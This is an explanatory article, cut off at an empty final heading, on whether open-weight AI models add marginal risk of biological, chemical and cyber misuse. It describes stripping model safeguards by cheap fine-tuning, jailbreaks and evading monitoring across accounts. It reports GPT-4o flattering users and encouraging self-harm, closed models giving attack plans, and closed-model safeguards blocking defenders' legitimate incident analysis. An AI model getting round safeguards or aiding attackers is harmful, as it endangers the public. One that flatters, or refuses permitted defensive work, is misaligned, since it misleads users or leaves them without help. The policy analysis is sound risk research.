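# Do open-weight AI models a few months behind the frontier add to the risk of biological, chemical and cyber misuse?

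## What open weights, uplift and marginal risk mean

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training, which is expensive, sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model as a service. These are called closed models, and they include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Other developers publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. These are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

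The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. In 2026, frontier models are closed, and the best open-weight models trail them by months. People who study AI misuse disagree about whether releasing such open-weight models lets anyone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack they otherwise couldn't.

One reason for concern is that closed developers have begun to treat their own models as possible hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests, monitoring and account bans. Most of them work only while users have to go through the developer to reach the model, and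 publishing the weights removes that requirement. But much of the information the models can provide is in textbooks and journals, and an attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. Most of the argument is therefore about how much more an attacker could do with the release than without it.

### What a download gives its user

A customer of a closed service sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, this arrangement lets the developer see what customers ask and put filters around the model, and it prevents customers from retraining the model to remove its refusals.

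Someone who holds the weights is free of all this. They can run the model on their own hardware, where no record of the conversation reaches the developer. They can leave the filters out, a step that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call trivial. And they can change the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Businesses fine-tune models to suit their own documents, and other people fine-tune them to get rid of refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that somebody has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The effort is often small: Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. (Their framework is the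 joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, so it comes partly from a developer with an interest in releasing.)

This freedom has limits, because running or retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and some expertise. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers working with a single machine, professional teams able to retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. They think the risk at the frontier is concentrated in the last tier. But they also point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then only need to download it.

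That point seems right about refusals but weaker about the cost of running the model. An amateur without the hardware will often have to rent the model from a hosting company. Hosts know which models their customers use, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes, and could work with developers on some monitoring.

Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. They trick the models with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and researchers have overridden refusals through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. In these cases, the developer still has a chance to notice and can close the account.

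"Open-weight" also means less than "open-source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many releases come with a licence that forbids harmful uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms are very effective, noting that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

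### Why nobody can withdraw a release

Casper and colleagues compare two episodes at OpenAI that show the difference between closed and open weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every customer. The company later released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar problem in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and asked hosting sites to do the same. It could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded, which they could keep sharing directly with one another.

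Open-weight models are also hard to fix after release. The developer of a closed model can install a fix for every user at once, but if the developer of an open-weight model releases a safer version, an attacker will keep using the old one.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. This makes waiting more valuable than it would be if mistakes were reversible. On the day of release, the developer has to judge abilities that users may only discover afterwards, with better tools and more fine-tuning than the developer tried. The developer should also test the model as a capable attacker could modify it, since that version may be much more dangerous than the one released. One response is to release in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security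 partners examine GLM-5.3, then offered it to customers as a service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete.

### Uplift and its forms

Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, or the speed or quality of their work. Researchers measure it by comparing people who do a task with AI to people who do it without. The result depends heavily on who takes part. Most of the worry is about novices, people without training in the relevant field, though each study uses its own definition.

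The word covers several kinds of help, and an attacker could replace some of them much more easily than others.

The simplest kind of help is finding information. A model answers a question that a search engine or a library would also have answered, perhaps more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of pandemic pathogens, about which open models and the public internet can both provide accurate information.

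Combining information is harder to replace. The relevant facts may be spread across dozens of papers, some outdated and some wrong, and somebody has to choose among them and make a plan that fits the available resources. A trained person can read the papers and judge which ones matter, but a novice may not be able to, even with every document.

Another kind of help is troubleshooting, when an attempt has failed and the person does not know why. Experienced practitioners often recognise the fault from tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Without a model, a person would usually ask an experienced colleague, but an attacker may not have one or may not dare to ask. Evaluators now test models for troubleshooting separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-release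 tests of gpt-oss-120b included a measure of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

Finally, a model can do the work itself. An agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run a program, read the result and decide on the next step while the person supplies little more than the goal. This matters most for cyber attacks, because they are carried out through software and an agent can in principle complete one from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues note that agents can already find previously unknown software flaws. Biological and chemical work still requires a person to handle the materials in a laboratory.

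*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) draws a further distinction that applies to all of these, between capability uplift, which makes an attack better, and throughput uplift, which lets the same attacker carry out more attacks. A scammer who could already write one convincing email, and can now send ten thousand, has gained only throughput uplift.

### The marginal-risk framework

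Uplift is how much a model helps the person using it. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond a stated baseline, which is what attackers would have used otherwise. An open-weight model may give a novice a great deal of uplift compared with a search engine, yet its release adds no marginal risk if an equally good model was already available. Counterfactual availability refers to whether the same help could have come from elsewhere at similar cost and effort.

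Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers from universities, companies and civil society, turned this idea into a six-step procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They tried it out on cases including the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the way it would happen, and the people who might do it with their resources. For automated flaw-finding these range from lone hackers to states.
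2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How much of this would go on without open models? Attackers have had automated flaw-finding tools for years. They also enjoy a built-in advantage, since they need one flaw and the defender has to worry about all of them.
3. **List the existing defences.** Organisations layer their protections so that one hole does not expose everything, pay outsiders to report flaws, and run the same flaw-finding tools on their own systems first.
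4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Only here does the open model come in, set against the risk and the defences already described. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating flaw-finding with open models. They doubted, too, that closed developers could reliably catch such use, because searching for flaws is ordinary work for security professionals.
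5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** The same models can extend defenders' testing tools and help them analyse malicious files, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** This analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

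They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind, but reached the opposite conclusion about sexualised images of real people made without consent. Open models let people with no skill make images that had once required some, developers of closed models could enforce restrictions that developers of open models could not, and there were few plausible defences. So the procedure is not built to favour release. The cyber conclusion, though, depends on the assumptions in the sixth step, which anyone using it in 2026 has to check again for that year's models.

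Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They concluded that these six studies do not, on their own, show that open models increase the risk, though the studies are not necessarily wrong. The incomplete studies also do not show that the risk is small.

The procedure has limits that its creators state. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or consider the downsides of not releasing, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, built its 2024 report to the President, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, around the same concept of marginal risk. NTIA concluded that even with perfect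 forecasts of what models will be able to do, quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult".

### The arithmetic

The numbers are hard to get, but the way they fit together is simple. Murray and colleagues build their estimates of misuse from four quantities: how many people attempt a given attack, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The first two multiplied together give the number of attempts. The harm that a release adds is then:

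added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the release − chance of success without it) × harm per success

with a separate calculation for each kind of attacker, and the results summed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year. If they have only the internet to help them, 0.1% of attempts succeed. If they use a closed model with safeguards, 0.15% succeed. If they use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, 0.2% succeed, or an expected 0.4 successes a year.

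| What attackers would have used otherwise | Chance of success without the release | Expected successes a year without it | Successes a year that the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| An equally capable open-weight model, already released | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0 |

Depending on the row of the table, the release adds an average of one success every five years, one every ten years, or none. The model and the attackers are the same in every row. Three analysts could accept every figure in the table, disagree only about which row to use, and each be convinced that the others had the facts wrong.

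Presentation can widen the gap further. One can accurately describe the open-weight model as doubling an attacker's chance of success compared with the internet, or as raising it by one in a thousand. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on the last term of the formula, the harm a successful attack would cause. It is plainly tolerable for a nuisance, but 0.2 expected successes a year would be a catastrophe if each were an engineered pandemic.

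The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a release may change that number too. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider both how AI lets existing attackers try more often and how it might lead less sophisticated people to try at all. Suppose the open-weight model leads to another 50 attempts a year. Then 250 attempts at 0.2% yield 0.5 expected successes, so the release adds 0.3 to the internet baseline instead of 0.2. A study that measures only how well volunteers perform a task will not capture these extra attempts. A release could also lower the risk if defenders use the same model to close off routes of attack, reducing everyone's chance of success.

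An average success rate can also hide which attackers a release helps. Suppose 10 of the 200 attempts a year come from trained teams and 190 from novices, and that at first the teams succeed 2% of the time and the novices never do. That gives the same 0.2 successes a year as before. A release that doubles the teams' success rate to 4% and doesn't help the novices adds 0.2 successes a year. A release that doesn't help the teams but raises the novices' rate from zero to 0.1% adds almost as many, 0.19. But a trained team's success might do far more damage than a novice's, and a measure that stops one group may not stop the other, so the sum has to count each kind of attacker separately.

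Real figures for these quantities mostly do not exist. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks provides little more than an upper limit on the risk. They instead use structured guesses from experts, who see the hardest task on a standard test that an imagined model can solve and estimate how likely a given criminal group would be to succeed with that model's help. To check one part of the method, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities from an estimate of the risk without AI, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. This is some reassurance that the expert could spot a bad number, but the check did not test whether experts can predict the effect of models that no criminal has yet used.

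### Choosing a baseline

The table has three baselines, and the literature contains more. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. NTIA's baseline includes closed models and other existing technologies, among them AI models too small to count as "dual-use foundation models" under the executive order that commissioned its report. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing open release with a more restricted release of the same model, and warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since its safeguards may not stop all misuse. In the example, the figure of 0.15% for the closed model reflects an assumption about how well those safeguards work. If they stopped every attacker, the closed model would offer no more than the internet does, and the second row would match the first.

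A release can also be compared with what other developers would have released anyway. Suppose another developer would have released an equally capable open-weight model six months later. Measured against the closed model, the release then adds 0.1 successes a year for only half a year, or 0.05 in total. On this view, the harm of a release depends on how much earlier it comes than the next equally capable open-weight model.

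Which baseline fits best depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to publish one model has to include competitors' existing open-weight models in its baseline. A government considering a rule for all open-weight releases cannot include competitors' future models, because the rule would affect whether they are released. Someone asking whether AI as a whole has made attacks easier should compare with a world without AI. Many disputes over open weights look like disagreements about evidence when the parties are answering different questions.

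A weakness of the company's baseline is that it changes as new models are released. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it posed no substantially greater danger than existing models, open or closed, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard is a moving target. In the invented example, suppose ten releases in a row each raise the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Each adds 0.02 successes a year, which any developer might reasonably call negligible. Together they raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% and add 0.2 successes a year, and none of the releases can be withdrawn. Tse and colleagues accept the comparison with existing models as a test for single releases, but they want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change has shifted the point at which release stops being acceptable.

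## The view that release adds little

People who think open-weight releases add little to the risk of misuse give four main reasons. Much of what a model could tell an attacker is already in papers, textbooks and search results. Attackers usually lack other things, such as materials, laboratory skill and organisation. Anyone who wants a model's help can get it from a closed model or an older open one. Open models also help defenders and researchers at least as much as they help attackers.

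Among those who think release adds little, biosecurity scholars mostly write about published information and laboratory skill, cybersecurity commentators focus on the models attackers already have, and technology companies focus on defence.

### Published information

In the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn uses the availability of published information to challenge the fear that open models would teach amateurs to make biological weapons. The essay starts from a "Principle of Substitution", under which anyone who wants to restrict open models on these grounds should have evidence that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere.

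To see whether such evidence existed, 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several led to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models. It thought a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, though probably not by much yet, but it had not published the data behind this judgement. 1a3orn considered the statement "more than zero evidence" but a poor basis for policy.

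The one cited experiment that tested the question directly had no comparison group using a search engine. Three groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named four candidate pathogens and described in general terms how someone might obtain them. 1a3orn found most of the alarming material with a handful of Google searches. In a follow-up experiment, which also had no group working without chatbots, people with some training in biology questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of which the researchers had modified to remove its refusals. The participants found several, but not all, of the necessary steps. The researchers had compiled their list of the steps from scientific publications and the internet, so the complete answer was already public.

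The follow-up responded that models make information much easier to understand and make it much easier to judge what is feasible, not that they provide information people can't get otherwise. 1a3orn replied that if Google's search method had not been invented until 2020, worried biologists could have written the same paragraph about search engines, and few people would think it justified banning them.

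The thought experiment shows that convenience alone is a weak reason for a ban, but convenience could still raise the risk. Search engines may have made some attacks more likely and still have been worth having. This is consistent with 1a3orn's own principle, since 1a3orn dismisses the model's contribution only where using a substitute would mean "a little inconvenience". How much inconvenience would stop an attacker is an empirical question, and the essay has no data on it either.

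Readers of the essay also pointed to a footnote in the policy paper saying that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. The paper called for developers to assess each model and be willing to hold some back. The essay did show that there was much less evidence than the number of citations suggested, but a lack of evidence about 2023 models could not show what later models would do.

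*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and also concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. Some of the reviewers worked at the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. By then, three studies had included a comparison with internet access. Two of them, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant advantage for people with a model, though studies of that size can miss a modest effect. The third, Anthropic's own test of Claude 3, found "minor uplift", but the company did not report how many people took part or make clear whether the result was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues did not rule out that more capable models would change their conclusion.

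A trial would refute the argument if untrained people with an unrestricted open model clearly outperformed similar people who had the same amount of time but only the internet and textbooks.

### What attackers lack

1a3orn's other test, the "Blocker Principle", is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn argues that if information made up only 0.1% of the difficulty of producing a biological weapon, a model could remove only that 0.1%.

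Whether people lack the materials or skill to cause harm is a separate question from whether the information is public. A model could reveal a closely guarded secret to someone who then fails for lack of materials. Someone with a laboratory, materials and skill might need only a written method, and could find it in a journal as easily as through a chatbot. The model adds nothing in either case, but for different reasons, so evidence against one reason does not refute the other.

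Scholars of past weapons programmes have long emphasised obstacles other than information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, the guest on Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, is known for work on how poor organisation and missing tacit knowledge held back states and terrorists. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from a mentor at the bench. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain from a malicious intention, through a design and a living agent, to testing and dispersal. Information helps mainly at the early stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

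In cyber attacks, the scarce resource may be computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and made it available to only a few partners. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guessed that running an open model of that size would take around a hundred high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He thought the best attackers would get better tools but teenagers would not. Lambert warned readers not to treat his figures as established, and he allowed that cyber abuse might turn out to be a red line for open releases. The cost would be prohibitive for a teenager, but it could be a reasonable business expense for a gang expecting a large ransom.

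The 99.9% and 0.1% in 1a3orn's example are misleading if they suggest that difficulties add up like items on a bill. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has an 80% chance of arriving at a sound plan, then a 10% chance of getting the materials, then a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 0.4%

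A model that makes the plan perfect raises the overall chance of success only from 0.4% to 0.5%, much as the argument predicts. But if a model coaches the attacker through the laboratory work and raises the chance of success there from 5% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 1.6%, four times the original figure. Help with the scarcest skill makes the most difference because that skill has the most room to improve. The argument therefore works well for models that only supply information, and for materials, which a chatbot cannot provide, but it does not show that a model able to teach the missing skill would add little risk.

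The figure of 30,000 capable people can also support the case that release adds risk, because scarce intent offers much less protection once skill is common. If one person in a million wants to cause a pandemic, and such people are as common among the skilled as among everyone else, the expected number with both the skill and the intent is 0.03. If models raised the number of capable people to three million, the expected number would be three.

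Researchers disagree about whether models can supply such skill. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concludes that they can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, while a commentary from the University of Cambridge calls the transition to the physical world "a significant pinch point" because designs need repeated physical testing. A laboratory trial could refute the argument from scarce skill by showing that novices with a model complete the practical work much more often than novices without one. So could a well-documented case of attackers who lacked only knowledge that a model would have given them. As a possible example, one paper that 1a3orn reviewed hypothesized that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed partly because its lead scientist misunderstood a basic point, which ChatGPT readily explains, about the agent he was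 trying to make. The paper left open whether a chatbot would have taught him better than a search engine.

### Other models an attacker could use

When Anthropic announced Mythos, some sceptics replied that cheap open models could already do much of the same work. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's discovery of a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Newport reports in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that when the security expert Stanislav Fort gave eight existing open-weight models a chance to find the same flaw, all eight found it. Marcus agrees in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open models can do a fair amount of what Mythos can, but only in a simplified set-up. This matters because an attacker would have to find flaws without anyone simplifying the task first.

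These writers were playing down a closed model, not defending open releases, but their point applies to both. If older open models are good enough for an attack, publishing a newer one adds little, but only because earlier releases have already given attackers something useful. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, in roughly this way. He thinks the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's powerful offensive abilities out of malicious hands.

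The other part of the argument, that attackers can use closed models, depends on how well those models' safeguards work. In the previous section's invented example, the open release adds 0.1 successes a year. If safeguards made the closed model no more useful to attackers than the internet, the same release would add 0.2.

Closed developers are trying to improve their safeguards by learning from misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it had banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. So closed models sometimes help people who might misuse them, but those people also risk being caught. The argument about "determined" attackers also covers only some of the people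 that a release might help, because a refusal that a patient and skilled attacker may get past would make a less committed one give up.

Evidence that persistent attackers could not get help from closed models, and then got it from open ones, would refute the claim that closed models already provide that help. The claim that older open models are just as useful to attackers would be wrong if a new release could do something attackers need that older models could not do with the same tools and effort.

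### Help for defenders

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of leading US models. Its release set off an industry campaign against restrictions on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The campaign's main document is an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, counted 77 initial signatories, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and security companies such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI was a later signatory (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

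Much of the letter is about cost, competition and American leadership. On misuse, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that open models let many outside researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models, they say, can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories offer no measurements to support these claims. They discuss only cyber attacks, so they make no case that openness helps defend against biological or chemical weapons.

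Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models, but the view also has supporters without that interest. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group, argues that people need to examine AI systems to understand and counter attacks, though it also criticises Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as self-serving. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open source would help people deploy AI more safely, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 he was again arguing for distributing AI broadly, in an essay that Fortune (2026) covered.

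The best concrete example comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending stolen credentials to anyone else. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards on closed models can weaken security, but Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

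The example casts some doubt on the claim that attackers can simply use closed models, since safeguards that blocked professionals investigating a break-in presumably block some criminals too. Attackers may be more willing than defenders to disguise their requests or spend days on a jailbreak, but this is more likely to be true of persistent attackers than casual ones. The open model's benefit to defenders also depends on what else they can use. Closed developers could give vetted security teams access to models with fewer restrictions, which would reduce the open model's advantage to things like privacy and control. Hugging Face lacked such access when it needed it, which is a real problem, but one that closed developers could reduce.

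Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a company post on 27 July. He agreed with many of its claims about competition and customer control, and denied having sought a ban. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions. His company sells closed models, so it has an interest too, but the letter does not address his example.

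It is hard to maintain both that open models will transform medical research and that they will give a would-be attacker nothing beyond what is in the library. 1a3orn argued that faster cures for several cancers could easily outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. A commenter on the essay replied that a model able to help substantially with curing cancer would probably also help with biological weapons, and that a pandemic could kill vastly more people than anthrax did.

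The argument for releasing a model because it helps defenders would fail for a given kind of attack if the release led to more damage than defenders could prevent with that model. The argument would also be much weaker if defenders with vetted access to closed models did just as well without the release.

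## The view that release adds meaningful uplift

People who think open-weight releases add meaningful uplift mostly accept that the relevant information is already public. They worry that a model makes that information much easier to use, and that a developer can do little about misuse once the weights are released.

The view has supporters in biosecurity research, at Anthropic, and among people with no obvious stake in the AI industry. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, thinks it is "only a matter of time" before rogue states and terrorist groups try to use open models to develop biological weapons, novel toxins or dirty bombs. His forecast is about attempts, and the further claim that open models would make those attempts more dangerous rests on five arguments. A reader can accept some of them and reject others.

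### A tutor instead of a library

A model can combine information from scattered papers and explain whatever the reader doesn't follow, while a library leaves readers to choose among the papers themselves. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, compare such a model to a tutor who is expert in everything. They argue that if this tutor makes well-meaning life scientists more productive, it can presumably help malicious people too. They add that people's behaviour depends on how easy and feasible something looks. Someone who would have given up after an afternoon of confusing reading may therefore carry on.

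In 2023 they explored this at a hackathon at MIT, the follow-up experiment that 1a3orn criticised. Seventeen people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. That virus killed 50 to 100 million people, but its descendants still circulate and maintain people's immunity. The researchers chose it partly because they estimated a chance of about 95% that it would fail to spread today.

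The participants put their questions both to the original Llama 2 and to "Spicy", a version that outside developers had spent about $200 training to stop refusing. Participants had to state their pretended malicious purpose openly, because the weak safeguards of 2023 were expected to catch at least blatant requests, much as a future model's near-perfect safeguards would catch disguised ones. The comparison therefore stood in for one between a well-protected future model and a modified copy of it.

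The original version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. The researchers checked the chat logs against a list of the information an attacker would need. One participant had come very close to finding enough of it, and several had learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. Invented citations and false facts wasted a lot of the participants' time. In the researchers' own tests, Spicy could guide a user along the most accessible path in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore the wrong answers.

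The experiment can't show that either version is better than a search engine, because everyone could search the web but nobody worked with the internet alone. The 30-minute result doesn't show this either, because telling right answers from wrong ones is a large part of what experts can do and novices can't. Gopal and colleagues reply that people routinely ask models about things they could have looked up. That is a good reason to expect some uplift, but it doesn't show how much.

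### Help when something goes wrong

Scientific papers mostly describe the procedure that worked and leave out the failed attempts. An attacker can describe a failure to a model, answer follow-up questions, get a list of likely causes, and return with the next result. This makes the model a partial substitute for the experienced colleague the attacker lacks.

This argument implies a larger increase in risk than the first because help with laboratory work can raise an attacker's chance of success far more than help with planning, as in the invented example in the previous section. RAND's researchers also argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than scholars of past weapons programmes believe.

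Casper makes the related point that the harmful part of this skill is hard to separate from the useful part. He told Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a model that helps with legitimate virology experiments can probably also help with experiments to create harmful pathogens. A developer who builds a good laboratory assistant will therefore tend to help attackers troubleshoot too.

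Some evidence suggests that violent groups want this kind of help. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They described using major AI systems since 2023 to study failed attacks, among other things. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich. But these were conventional attacks, and the interviews can't establish how the group would have done without AI. The interviewees were also describing major frontier systems, so their accounts are better evidence that attackers value help with troubleshooting than that they need open weights to get it.

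Biology is harder to troubleshoot by conversation. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately, but may not know which details matter. Only laboratory trials can measure how far a model can make up for this by asking good questions.

### No monitoring, bans or recall

Someone who needs troubleshooting has to keep coming back, and each visit to a closed service is another chance for the developer to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs 200 exchanges about a dangerous project and that the developer has a 2% chance of spotting each one. The chance of getting through all of them undetected is

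0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or about 2%

The developer cannot detect any of these exchanges if the attacker is running downloaded weights. The calculation somewhat overstates the closed model's advantage, because it treats each exchange as an independent chance of detection. An attacker who finds a disguise that works once can probably reuse it, or can spread the questions over several accounts and services. Still, even unreliable monitoring may seriously hinder a long project, while doing little to stop a single question.

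Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a closed developer, at its best, can leave hazardous research out of the training data and train the model extensively to refuse, which now takes over a million hours of computing on specialised chips. It can also monitor requests, answers and whole conversations, and restrict users who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards. He thinks these safeguards together are "quite strong", though not perfect.

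Only safeguards built into the model itself remain after it is downloaded, and Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimates that training them away costs a few thousand dollars at most. He estimates that leaving hazardous material out of the training data improves resistance to tampering about tenfold, but that even then current techniques can withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

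Many users will not need to do the retraining themselves. Casper counted about 7,000 models without safeguards on Hugging Face in November 2025 and 15,000 in the autumn of 2026. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, though its count covers every repository that advertises such a model. The supply is large, but the counts are weak evidence of danger. Many of the models may be small or near-duplicates, and apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using them.

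The argument also assumes that closed developers use the tools they have. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Someone who can get a plan from a closed model doesn't need an open one for that purpose. The later section on safeguards covers how often monitoring stops people in practice.

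Casper and several co-authors, including Juelich, turned this reasoning into a forecast in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what led to it. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds taken from existing AI laws.

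Casper told the Harvard Gazette they could predict that the model involved in misuse would be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. He thought there were credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but conceded that biological and chemical attacks were harder to judge because there is less open research on them and no major incident has occurred.

An attack through a well-protected closed model would count against the prediction. But an attack through a badly protected closed model would confirm it as much as an attack through an open model would, so the prediction is more a test of whether safeguards matter than of whether openness does. Even after an attack with an open-weight model, investigators could not determine the marginal risk until they knew what the attackers would have used instead.

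Developers can't recall open weights, so they can't correct a mistaken decision that a model is safe to release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests that evaluations are better at revealing dangers than at showing that a model is safe. If testers find a dangerous ability, the developer knows it is there, but if they find nothing, they may have run the wrong tests. An open-weight developer therefore needs much better evidence before release. Özcan and colleagues accordingly want rigorous risk assessment to determine how openly a developer may release a model.

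### Small chances of very large harm

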